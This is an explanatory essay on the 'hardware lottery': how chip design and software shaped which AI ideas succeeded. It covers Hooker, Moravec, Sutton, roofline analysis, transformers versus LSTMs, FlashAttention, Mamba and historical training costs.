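# The hardware lottery and whether computing power set the pace of AI ideas

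## What is the hardware lottery, and what does it say about the pace of AI?

The term "hardware lottery" describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Sara Hooker introduced the term in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), while she worked at Google Brain, and drew most of her examples from the history of AI.

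Researchers published much of the mathematics behind today's AI decades before anyone could put it to much use, and forecasters disagree about what that delay implies. Some argue that if ideas in this field need thirty years to mature, and if artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do) still needs an idea that nobody has had, then AGI is probably a long way off. Others reply that researchers spent those decades waiting for fast chips and enough data, and that because both now exist, the next good idea could spread within a few years. Hooker's argument bears on this dispute but doesn't fully support either side.

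### Neural networks and what they cost to run

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might take the brightness of each pixel in a picture and produce a list of scores, one for each possible label, such as "cat" or "dog". It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. A deep network has many layers.

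A neural network's weights are set through training. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the answer is, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over many examples. Backpropagation is the standard way to find those directions. It works backward through the layers from the error at the output, computing how much a small change to each weight would change the error.

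Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition, so researchers measure the computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and running one example through it takes about 2 million FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice that, so training on a million examples takes about 6 trillion FLOP in total. This would take 69 days at a million FLOP/s and six seconds at a trillion.

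An ordinary processor, or CPU, can run almost any program, but only a few steps at a time. Engineers designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw images, which requires doing many simple calculations at once. The multiplications within a layer of a neural network don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands of them at the same time.

### How a good idea comes to look like a bad one

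Hooker's argument starts from the Anna Karenina principle, which comes from Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A happy marriage needs several things to go right, and the lack of any one can ruin it. Hooker argues that most breakthroughs in computer science also depend on several things going right. A good algorithm needs a machine that runs it at a tolerable speed and a programming language in which people can write it without too much difficulty. If either is missing, the experiment fails, and researchers treat the idea as a failure.

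Such a failure proves little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a new idea has a 50% chance of being good. Bad ideas never work, and good ones work only if the available hardware suits them, which happens one time in five. If someone tries the idea and it fails, the chance that it was good drops only to about 44%, because four in five good ideas would also have failed. A researcher who ignores hardware will take the same result as near proof that the idea was bad.

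Hooker thinks researchers had sensible reasons for ignoring hardware. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. General-purpose chips improved so fast that a specialised design could be obsolete before it had paid for itself. Developing a new chip also cost $30–80 million and took two to three years. Algorithm researchers could not influence any of this, so they took the hardware as given.

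Her short example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a mechanical computer that could in principle have carried out any computation. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. He died in 1871, and modern computers do not descend directly from his work. People lost his ideas, and engineers had to come up with conditional branching and the stored program again about a century later, when they had the electronics to show that both worked.

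Hooker's most important AI example is the neural network. By her account, backpropagation dates from the 1960s, and by 1989 researchers had combined it with the layered image-recognition design that later became standard. Yet deep networks won wide acceptance only about three decades later, a delay she attributes "in large part" to incompatible hardware.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, two programming languages that are good at handling logical statements. That suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as facts and if-then rules and the program reasons from them. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, and most people who worked on them used low-level languages such as C++. Matlab, which was more convenient, appeared in 1992, but a substantial body of software made for neural networks began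 to develop only in the 2000s. Hooker concludes that the long popularity of symbolic AI "cannot easily be seen as independent" of how well it fitted the tools.

The LISP example supports only a limited conclusion, because John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, designed the language for symbolic programs. LISP was therefore partly a result of the symbolic approach's popularity as well as a cause of it. Hooker also concedes that, in general, it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

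### Selection, pacing and adoption

People discussing this history tend to conflate three claims. The selection claim is that hardware helps determine which AI ideas succeed. The pacing claim is that past delays between an AI idea and its success were mainly due to insufficient computing power and data. The adoption claim is that, with computing power now plentiful, researchers would quickly take up an idea still missing for AGI once somebody found it.

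Hooker's examples fall into different categories. LISP is a case of selection, since two approaches competed and the tools suited one of them. Babbage's engine is at most an example of pacing, because no rival won in its place and computing as a whole came late.

The selection claim can be true while the pacing claim is false. If two language model designs were published in the same year and one won because it ran ten times faster on GPUs, the hardware would explain why that design won, but not why neither design existed twenty years earlier. Perhaps both needed a training technique that nobody had yet, and faster chips would not have supplied it.

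The adoption claim doesn't follow from the pacing claim either. Even if slow machines were the only thing that held up neural networks, the missing idea for AGI might still catch on slowly, because it might need data that nobody has collected, years of engineering, or a kind of calculation that GPUs do badly. Hooker gives some reason to worry about that last possibility. She argues that the more closely engineers fit their chips to today's neural networks, the harder it becomes to try anything else, and she cites capsule networks, an unusual image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs. So anyone strongly persuaded by the selection claim should be less confident in the adoption claim. The adoption claim also doesn't cover how long it will take to find the missing idea.

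Hooker mainly defends the selection claim. She also partly supports the pacing claim when she writes that the fit between hardware, software and algorithm has had a disproportionate effect on how fast AI changes direction. She is referring there to the kind of computing available, whereas the best-known defender of the pacing claim cared mostly about the amount.

### Moravec and the thirty years at 1 MIPS

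Hans Moravec wrote the first version of his argument as a doctoral student in robotics at Stanford. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared AI with the history of flight. Birds showed that flight was possible, but he argued that building an aircraft was very hard without a good enough engine. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, and refinements came more easily once people had some crude aeroplanes to study.

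He then estimated how far AI's computers fell short of the brain. The eye takes in about ten images a second, and Moravec estimated that the brain's visual system applies around a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each one. That makes 10,000 operations a second on images of a million points. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation. By this estimate, the brain was 1.6 million times faster. Moravec divided this by ten to allow for shortcuts that a program could use, which still left a gap of 100,000 times for vision alone.

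McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the computing power, and thought that existing computers might be enough if people programmed them well. He also argued from Moravec's own figures that anyone with a brute-force method for vision could show it working on a single picture in two days, since a thousand operations at 160 seconds each take about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

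The objection is sharp because it separates being slow from not knowing how. Its weakness is that hardly anyone writes a working vision program on the first attempt, and a researcher can make very few attempts if each takes two days per picture. Moravec had argued that faster machines would help by letting people compare rival schemes by experiment. McCarthy partly agreed, granting that the shortest route to AI might well include the millionfold increase. Moravec later gave some ground too. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he allowed that the view that computers are fast enough and only concepts are missing "can seem plausible for reasoning", but he called it preposterous for sight and hearing, where the raw data alone would overwhelm a computer.

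*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) explicitly links computing power to forecasts of AI. Moravec reported that many experienced AI researchers expected fully intelligent machines to take a few centuries, since fifty years of work had barely brought computers level with insects. He replied that the field had stalled for thirty of those years. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at around one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Funding had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so as prices fell, laboratories bought more machines and cheaper ones. A 1-MIPS computer cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, about $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 by 1990. After that the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998, and programs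 began to recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Moravec compared this with chess, where computer makers had lent programmers their biggest machines throughout and programs had kept improving.

If Moravec was right, the slow decades are a poor guide to what follows them, because they show how AI research went when computing power, its main input, did not grow.

The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded that computing power was the main input to AI progress. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech, handwriting and image analysis because they thought processor speed limited progress on them. Those researchers had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Progress that tracks computing power in the first group is weak evidence about the second. Hanson also asked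 why, if Moravec's theory was right, one should not dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

Moravec built a small model to examine the question. Each researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does each workstation. A workstation starts at 100 MIPS, full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, which takes about twenty halvings to close, so a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations have the machines they need in year 20. Dismissing all but ten and giving each of them a supercomputer moves the date forward only to year 14. Those ten would have to make every discovery that the thousand would have made in twenty years. Moravec didn't think they could, because discovery depends partly on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets."

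Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, a function giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of machine speed and number of researchers. In these terms, the pacing claim is that, over the decades in question, faster machines would have raised this rate a great deal, while extra researchers or new concepts would have raised it only a little. Moravec maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had vastly more of it.

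Another participant in the exchange, Włodzisław Duch, brought up Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which advertised its machines' speed in logical inferences per second but achieved little. Duch thought this showed that speed isn't enough without the right structure. Hooker mentions the project as one of several that built hardware for logic programming, which was of no use to neural networks. Both readings could be correct. Symbolic AI had machines built especially for it and still did not deliver, so favourable hardware does not guarantee that an approach will succeed.

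Moravec's own forecasts also deserve some caution. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts that he first put the requirement at a trillion operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10 trillion and moved the date to 2020 or 2030. Later he predicted 100 trillion, in a $1,000 computer, by about 2030. He reasonably blamed the early delay on funding that never came, but his estimate of the computing required had also grown a hundredfold.

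### The bitter lesson, and Hooker's doubt about it

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), made the most influential case for the importance of computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have ultimately worked best, by a large margin. Computing power seems roughly constant over the few years of a research project, so researchers look for gains by building in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but then the gains level off, computing gets much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it performs better.

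Sutton draws on four cases. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997. In Go, search and learning from self-play did the same some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features. He concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher, writes in *Reflections on 2025* that in early 2021 a simple system with far more computing power decisively beat the network designs he had spent months crafting. He then traced the lesson back to Moravec's 1976 essay.

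None of this quite amounts to the claim that computing power set the pace of AI ideas. Sutton gives two conditions when he writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He does not say how long it would have taken to find the means without the computation.

Hooker and Sutton disagree about what a method's success proves. Sutton treats computation as one quantity that keeps getting cheaper, so a method that wins as the quantity grows has shown its worth. Hooker argues that a method can only show that it scales on machines that exist, so the list of winners may contain only the methods that happened to fit those machines. Sutton's first example, computer chess, gives her some support. He notes himself that the winning program had special hardware. By Moravec's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS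 computer when it was playing chess but had about 1,000 MIPS for anything else, a factor of 3,000 that came from chips fitted to one algorithm. Computer chess did not depend entirely on such chips, though. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, reports that a program on a fast general-purpose computer won the Minnesota Open in 1977.

The two views are partly compatible. Sutton could be right that learning beats built-in knowledge, and Hooker could be right that hardware determines which kinds of learning get a chance to succeed. This effect may reinforce itself, because a chip makes money only if the use it was designed for lasts more than about three years, so chipmakers design for the calculations that successful networks already use.

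Hooker also doubted in 2020 that ever larger networks would keep producing gains. She compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon, and she has since repeated the criticism in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Results in the years just after her essay largely supported Sutton's view instead. But the success of large neural networks on chips made for them cannot show how a different method would have done on chips made for it, and Hooker argues that hardly anyone will pay for those chips until the method has a market.

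## Why does the same chip run one algorithm fast and another slowly?

How well an algorithm suits a chip depends largely on two of the chip's limits. Its peak calculation rate is the most operations per second its circuits can do, and its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel between those circuits and the chip's main memory. Two algorithms with the same number of calculations can take very different times if one has to move far more data.

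### Operations per byte

NVIDIA's H100 GPU, introduced in 2022, for example, has a listed bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second and a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary calculations with 16-bit numbers. The data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, but that figure assumes the chip can skip zero weights that occur in a regular pattern, and a footnote halves it for ordinary calculations.

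Dividing 990 by 3.35 gives about 295. If an algorithm does fewer than 295 operations for each byte it moves, the H100's arithmetic circuits run out of numbers and wait. The number of operations per byte is the algorithm's arithmetic intensity. In *Roofline* (2008), Williams, Waterman and Patterson expressed the limit in one line:

attainable speed = min(peak rate, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

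On a graph, the attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the peak rate, then stays flat. The point where it levels off is called the ridge point, which for the H100 is at an intensity of 295.

Neural networks constantly multiply matrices by other matrices and by vectors (single columns of numbers), and these two calculations fall on opposite sides of the ridge. For 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the intensity of multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix as MNK / (MK + NK + MN). The table applies this formula to an H100 multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix either by another matrix of the same size or by a vector of 4,096 numbers.

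| | Matrix × matrix | Matrix × vector |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 34 million |
| Bytes moved | 101 million | 34 million |
| Operations per byte | about 1,365 | about 1 |
| Time to calculate at peak rate | 139 microseconds | 0.03 microseconds |
| Time to move the data | 30 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| Highest possible share of peak rate | 100% | about 0.3% |

The difference comes from how often the chip reuses the data it fetches. When the H100 multiplies two matrices, it can fetch each number once and use it 4,096 times. When it multiplies a matrix by a vector, it fetches 16.8 million weights and uses each one once. Multiplying the two matrices involves 4,096 times as much arithmetic but takes only about 14 times as long.

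Running one example through a layer of a neural network means multiplying a matrix by a vector, and training would be very slow if the computer handled examples one at a time. Researchers therefore batch examples, so that the computer runs many through the layer together and uses each weight for all of them. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives one layer an intensity of 1 for a single example and 315 for a batch of 512. A layer 4,096 numbers wide needs a batch of about 345 to reach the H100's ridge point. Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional networks used to recognise images, notes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) that there is no algorithmic reason to batch examples. People do it because it makes parallel work easy to find. A method that had to learn from each experience before having the next one could not use batching.

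Faster chips also widen the gap between methods. Williams and his coauthors compared two generations of a processor, the Opteron X2 and X4. The X4 calculated slightly more than four times as fast but had the same memory bandwidth, so the ridge point moved from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Algorithms with an intensity below 1 ran no faster on the X4. In NVIDIA's GPUs, the ridge point for 16-bit numbers rose from about 139 in the V100 to 153 in the A100 and 295 in the H100.

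A comparison over a longer period shows how this affects competition between ideas. An algorithm that does two operations per byte on 64-bit numbers could reach the full speed of the Opteron X2 system, 17.6 billion FLOP/s. On an H100 it could reach 6.7 trillion, about 380 times as fast. A rival made of large matrix multiplications could reach the same speed as the first algorithm on the Opteron, but 67 trillion on an H100, about 3,800 times as fast. The first algorithm therefore went from matching its rival to running at a tenth of its speed, even though both got faster. So the selection claim can hold even when computing gets cheaper for everybody.

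### Waiting, branching and scattered data

The roofline is only an upper limit, and it assumes that the chip has enough independent work to do. NVIDIA describes a program that leaves nearly the whole chip idle even though its intensity is high enough for full speed. The program fetches 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations on them, an intensity of 1,000, but it runs in a single thread (one sequence of instructions), and a GPU reaches its peak only with many threads at once. More generally, by Amdahl's law, if 1% of a program's running time goes to steps that have to happen in order, no amount of parallel hardware can make the program more than 100 times faster.

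Branching also wastes parallel hardware. An NVIDIA GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that all carry out the same instruction at the same time. If half the threads in a group need one side of an if-then choice and half need the other, the group works through both sides in turn, with half its threads idle each time. Matrix multiplication involves no such choices, but programs that follow different rules for different inputs, such as symbolic AI programs, involve many.

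Sparse networks, in which most of the weights are zero, should run fast because the computer can skip the zeros. But if the remaining weights are scattered irregularly, the computer also has to store and fetch each one's position, and it uses each weight only once. Williams and colleagues give multiplication of a sparse matrix by a vector an intensity of 0.17 to 0.25, which would limit an H100 to about 1% of its 64-bit peak. Torsten Hoefler, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, points out that brains are not densely connected and that artificial networks are dense "for technical reasons". *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models* (Hoefler, 2025) reports that removing 95% of the connections from several common networks leaves their quality essentially the same and cuts the number of operations by a factor of up to 20. To cut the running time by the same factor, the chip would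 have to run the remaining scattered operations as efficiently as dense ones.

Even a small change in the size of a matrix can make a chip take much longer to multiply it. GPUs divide a large multiplication into tiles, and in one of NVIDIA's examples an A100 handles 108 tiles at a time. A matrix with 1,536 columns divides into exactly 108 tiles. Adding eight columns creates nine more, which need a second round that leaves most of the chip unused. NVIDIA finds that this 0.5% increase in work roughly doubles the time. A researcher who happened to test a new idea at the wrong width could easily conclude that the idea itself was slow.

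The last kind of misfit is in precision. AI chips get much of their speed from storing numbers in few bits, which makes the arithmetic circuits smaller and reduces the data to move. When it doesn't skip zeros, the H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 67 trillion on 64-bit numbers. An algorithm that needs the full 64 bits, perhaps because it subtracts nearly equal quantities, therefore has a peak speed 15 to 30 times lower than one that can use 16 or 8 bits. Low precision can also make a good idea look like a bad one, which is Hooker's worry on a small scale. LeCun recommended 32-bit numbers for research because otherwise nobody can be sure that an experiment didn't fail only for lack of accuracy.

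### Why a transformer trains in parallel and an LSTM does not

The two best-known designs for processing text differ most in how much of their work has to happen in order. An LSTM (long short-term memory, an older design) reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. In simplified form, its memory after word *t* is

h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1))

where x(t) is the list of numbers representing the word, h(t−1) is the memory after the previous word, W and U are matrices of weights, and f is a curved function. The computer can calculate W·x(t) for every word at once, because it has the whole text from the start. It can't do the same for U·h(t−1), since the memory after word 999 doesn't exist until the computer has worked through the 998 words before it. For a single text, each step is also a matrix multiplied by a vector, the slow case in the table. Batching hundreds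 of texts fixes the intensity but doesn't shorten the chain.

The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, has no such memory. For each position in a text, it calculates a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. In an operation called attention, it multiplies the query from one position by the keys from all the others to score how relevant they are, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1 using a function called softmax, and averages the values using those proportions as weights. If Q, K and V are matrices with one row per position, attention for the whole text is softmax(QKᵀ)V, or two large matrix multiplications with a softmax between them.

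During training, the text already contains the correct next word at every position, so a transformer can make and check all its predictions at once, as long as later words are hidden from each prediction. Its layers still have to run in order, but their number doesn't depend on the length of the text. PaLM-540B, a Google language model, has 118 layers and trained on passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Hoefler. An LSTM would need at least 2,048 sequential steps to read one such passage. Hoefler also estimates that over 95% of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which he calls a great fit for GPUs.

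The transformer does extra arithmetic to get this advantage. Doubling the length of a text doubles an LSTM's work but quadruples the number of attention scores. The advantage also shrinks when the trained model generates text, because it must then finish one token before starting the next, just as an LSTM does. Still, training speed determines how many designs researchers can try and how large they can make them. Whether a transformer also learns more from each operation is a separate question that researchers can answer only with scaling experiments.

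### Fitting algorithms to the chip

Programmers can often rearrange a calculation to suit the chip better, and attention is an example. Early implementations suited GPUs less well than you would expect from attention's two matrix multiplications. The GPU wrote the full table of scores to its main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote out the result and read it again for the last multiplication. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a million scores, and the softmax does very little arithmetic on each.

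In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) avoided most of that traffic. The A100 chip they used has a small memory beside its arithmetic circuits, roughly ten times as fast as its main memory. Their kernel (a small program tuned to one kind of chip) loads a block of queries, keys and values into this fast memory, does all the steps there and writes out only the final averages.

The softmax seems to rule this out, because turning scores into proportions requires the total over all of them. The solution is to keep two running numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum of the exponentials so far, ℓ, with m subtracted from every score to keep the numbers small. When a new block arrives, the kernel combines the two sums:

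ℓ(new) = e^(m(old) − m(new)) · ℓ(old) + e^(m(block) − m(new)) · ℓ(block)

It rescales the partial averages in the same way. After the last block, the result matches that of the ordinary method, apart from rounding. For the backward pass of training, the kernel recalculates the scores instead of storing them.

In a test on a GPT-2 model, recalculating increased the arithmetic by 13%, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. The new method ran almost six times as fast, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

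Dao and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why many earlier attempts to speed up attention had not been widely adopted. Those methods approximated the scores so that the number of operations grew in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Many were no faster in practice, because they reduced arithmetic when memory traffic was the bottleneck. The team also built a sparse version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks of scores and ran two to four times faster than the original. Sparsity can therefore speed up an algorithm on a GPU if the zeros come in blocks.

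FlashAttention is evidence that the chip alone doesn't determine what an algorithm can do. By making long inputs practical, it also produced the first transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test that presents an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels. Transformers had failed on Path-X before 2022 for lack of a better program, though someone could have blamed the transformer itself or the GPU. But the example also supports Hooker, because skilled programmers put this effort into the design that already dominated, which raised the standard that any rival had to beat.

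Programmers have to optimise attention code again for each generation of chips. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, pairs FlashAttention-3 with NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and FlashAttention-4 with their successor, Blackwell. According to *Attn-QAT* (2026), Blackwell's B200 roughly doubles the H100's speed at matrix multiplication but calculates exponentials, which the softmax needs, no faster. Using 4-bit numbers makes the multiplications up to four times as fast again, but attention gains much less overall because the softmax now limits its speed. The later B300 handles 32 exponentials per clock tick in each processing unit, up from 16 on the B200 (*FLAMIA*, 2026), so it suits attention better. Even two chips of the same generation can need different code. *MpFA* (2026) explains that kernels written for consumer Blackwell cards cannot make full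 use of the data-centre version.

*Mamba* (2023) applied similar methods to a design that, like an LSTM, carries a memory from word to word. Each number in the memory is updated as h(t) = a(t)·h(t−1) + b(t), where a(t) sets how much of the old value to keep and b(t) is what the current word adds. Earlier designs in this family used the same a at every position, which allowed a mathematical shortcut for processing the whole text. Mamba lets both a(t) and b(t) depend on the current word so that the model can retain information selectively, but this rules out the shortcut.

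The computer can still process the steps in parallel. Suppose one step multiplies the memory by a₁ and adds b₁, and the next multiplies it by a₂ and adds b₂. Together they multiply it by a₁a₂ and add a₂b₁ + b₂, which is a single step of the same form. The computer can therefore merge all neighbouring pairs at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 positions, ten rounds give the combined effect of the whole text, and about ten more fill in the memory at every position in between. This method is called a parallel scan, and the Mamba paper cites a 1990 description of it. The kernel also keeps the memory in the chip's fast storage while it works. *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), a survey of these models, puts the resulting speed-up at 20 to 40 times.

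An LSTM cannot use the scan this way because it passes its memory through the curved function f at every step, and two such steps don't combine into a single step of the same form. Mamba's update leaves that function out. Fitting the chip therefore constrained what Mamba could calculate, whereas FlashAttention changed only how a computer calculates attention.

### Binary and smooth neurons

Hardware may have constrained neural networks from the beginning. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most artificial neurons were binary. Each added up its weighted inputs and gave one of two outputs, depending on whether the total passed a threshold. LeCun attributes this largely to how slow multiplication was. When every input is either on or off, a computer can find the weighted sum without multiplying, by adding up the weights of the inputs that are on.

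Backpropagation does not work with threshold neurons, because a slight change to a weight rarely pushes the total across the threshold and so rarely changes the output. Smooth neurons, whose output rises gradually, respond to slight changes, but they need actual multiplication. LeCun writes that they became practical only when workstations approached a million floating-point multiply-and-add steps per second, and he gives this as one reason backpropagation did not emerge until the late 1980s.

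If he is right, hardware had an effect that Hooker's cases of failed experiments don't capture, because it led researchers to settle on a kind of neuron that the better training method couldn't train. The threshold he gives should not be taken too strictly, though. By Moravec's account, AI programs typically ran at about a million instructions per second from 1960 onward. One multiplication and addition could take several instructions, or many on a machine without floating-point circuits, but a patient researcher could probably have trained a small network of smooth neurons well before the workstations arrived. The computing time required may have discouraged people from pursuing the idea more than it prevented them from testing it.

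LeCun's experience with special-purpose chips suggests the opposite of his story about workstations. The Bell Labs group he worked in spent a decade building chips for neural networks. The speed of an early one, with 54 neurons, depended on how fast data could move on and off the chip, which is the bottleneck the roofline describes. A later chip called ANNA, built for convolutional networks, ran a handwritten-digit recognition network about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time, with comparable accuracy. It was nearly used commercially to read cheques and postal envelopes, but the developers chose software on ordinary signal processors instead. Within two years of ANNA, reprogrammable chips could run the same networks just as fast.

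## How far short of the needed computing power were earlier researchers?

The shortfall depends on what earlier researchers would have been training. A language model like those companies train in 2026 was far out of reach for most of the history of computing. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 200 million times less computation than that. The fastest computer of 1997 could probably have trained it within a few weeks.

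### A modern language model at 1946 prices

The most ambitious calculation is in MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026). In it, Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson argue that hardware efficiency, or how much computing a dollar buys, was the binding constraint on AI for about seventy years. A binding constraint is the input that limits progress at a given time, so more of the others would help little.

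Brown and Fogelson first point out how early some of the ideas appeared. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the pieces before it. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, in 1957, and was discussing deep networks by 1962. They then ask what Shannon would have had to pay for 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the amount they think a model such as Claude Opus needs.

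The cost estimates for the two older machines add the purchase price to the cost of electricity over the machine's working life, then divide by the number of operations it could do in that time. ENIAC, built for the US Army in 1946, cost $487,000 and used about $237,000 of electricity in nine years. At 500 FLOP/s, it could have done about 140 billion operations in that time. A single H100 now does that many in under a thousandth of a second. The 2026 estimate uses the price of renting H100s.

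| | ENIAC (1946) | Titan supercomputer (2012) | Rented H100s (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $487,000 plus electricity | $97 million plus electricity | $1.50 per chip per hour |
| Working life assumed | 9 years | 7 years | – |
| Share of peak speed assumed | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Resulting speed | 500 FLOP/s | 6.75 quadrillion FLOP/s | 396 trillion FLOP/s per chip |
| Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 dollars | $9 billion trillion | $12 billion | $105 million |

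The ENIAC figure is about 70 million times today's world economy. One Titan would have needed 470 years for the run, so the $12 billion would have paid for 67 Titans, each running for its full seven years. A government or a very large company could have afforded that in 2012, but a university laboratory could not.

Brown and Fogelson describe the fall in cost from ENIAC to Titan as 719 trillion-fold. Their own inputs give 719 billion, a thousand times less. The correction doesn't affect whether Shannon could have afforded the model, but it does change their conclusion that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012. With the right figure, it grew about 1.7 times as much.

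Even that ratio probably doesn't measure what they intended. They assume that investment in a typical notable model grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, or about 420 billion over 66 years. Spending can't have grown that much, since a budget of $1 would have become $420 billion. The rate looks like the growth of total training compute, which already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. If so, the corrected numbers support their argument, because compute per model grew about as fast as hardware got cheaper, and budgets hardly grew before 2012.

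Their claim that efficiency has improved only minimally since 2012 is weaker. They compare a 719-billion-fold gain over 66 years with a 114-fold gain over 14 years, but these are annual gains of about 51% and 40%. The recent figure also compares Titan's speed on 64-bit numbers with the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. The H100 is about 15 times slower on 64-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so using 64 bits for both machines would shrink the gain since 2012 to about 8-fold. Much of the improvement is therefore available only to algorithms that tolerate low precision, as neural networks do.

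The estimate for Titan relies on a weaker assumption than the others, because MIT FutureTech took the 25% share of peak speed from the judgment of two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5. The conclusion about ENIAC would be the same even if the true share were 10% or 50%.

So nobody could have trained a 2026 language model in the 1940s, whatever they knew. The calculation doesn't show that they knew enough, because it sets aside missing algorithms and data. Brown and Fogelson reply that faster machines would have produced the missing algorithms sooner, because impressive results would have attracted people and money and shown which directions were promising. They quote the neural-network researchers Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who complained in 1990 that the speed of ordinary computers limited the size of networks.

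That reply is plausible, but it concerns the computation needed to make neural networks look promising, which was much less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The relevant figure is the computation needed for the smallest experiment that would have persuaded other researchers, and such experiments are fairly well documented in image recognition.

### What graphics cards added between 2004 and 2011

Early attempts to use GPUs gave modest or hard-to-interpret gains. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to run a small network that finds text in pictures. Because the card was made for drawing, they had to set up the calculation as a drawing. They stored two matrices as images, then had the card fill the screen with a rectangle and calculate each pixel by multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of the other.

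Oh and Jung used a graphics card to run a neural network that detects text in images, cutting the time from 11.7 seconds on a CPU to 0.53 seconds, or about 20 times faster. Preparing the images, rather than running the network, took 0.47 of those 0.53 seconds. The network was already trained, so the test showed faster text detection but did not make any larger network trainable. Oh and Jung also don't name the CPU, which makes it hard to tell how demanding the comparison was.

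Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, also sped up training. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image to look for the same pattern in every position. On character recognition, their GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the usual program. But when they rearranged the calculation into large matrix multiplications and used a well-tuned library, an ordinary CPU ran it 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the usual program, so the GPU was only about a third faster than a CPU running efficient code.

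By 2009 the difference was much larger. NVIDIA had released CUDA, a system for running general programs on its graphics cards, so researchers no longer had to write their calculations as graphics operations. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples, on an NVIDIA GTX 280 and on a 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU. The GPU was 13 times faster on their smallest network and 73 times faster on their largest.

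Training that largest network, with 45 million weights, on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU instead of 35 hours. Raina and his coauthors thought such a network would need tens of millions of examples, so the GPU cut training from weeks or months to hours or days. Comparable networks in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. The team could now train a network with about 100 million weights, at least ten times the size of any published, in around a day.

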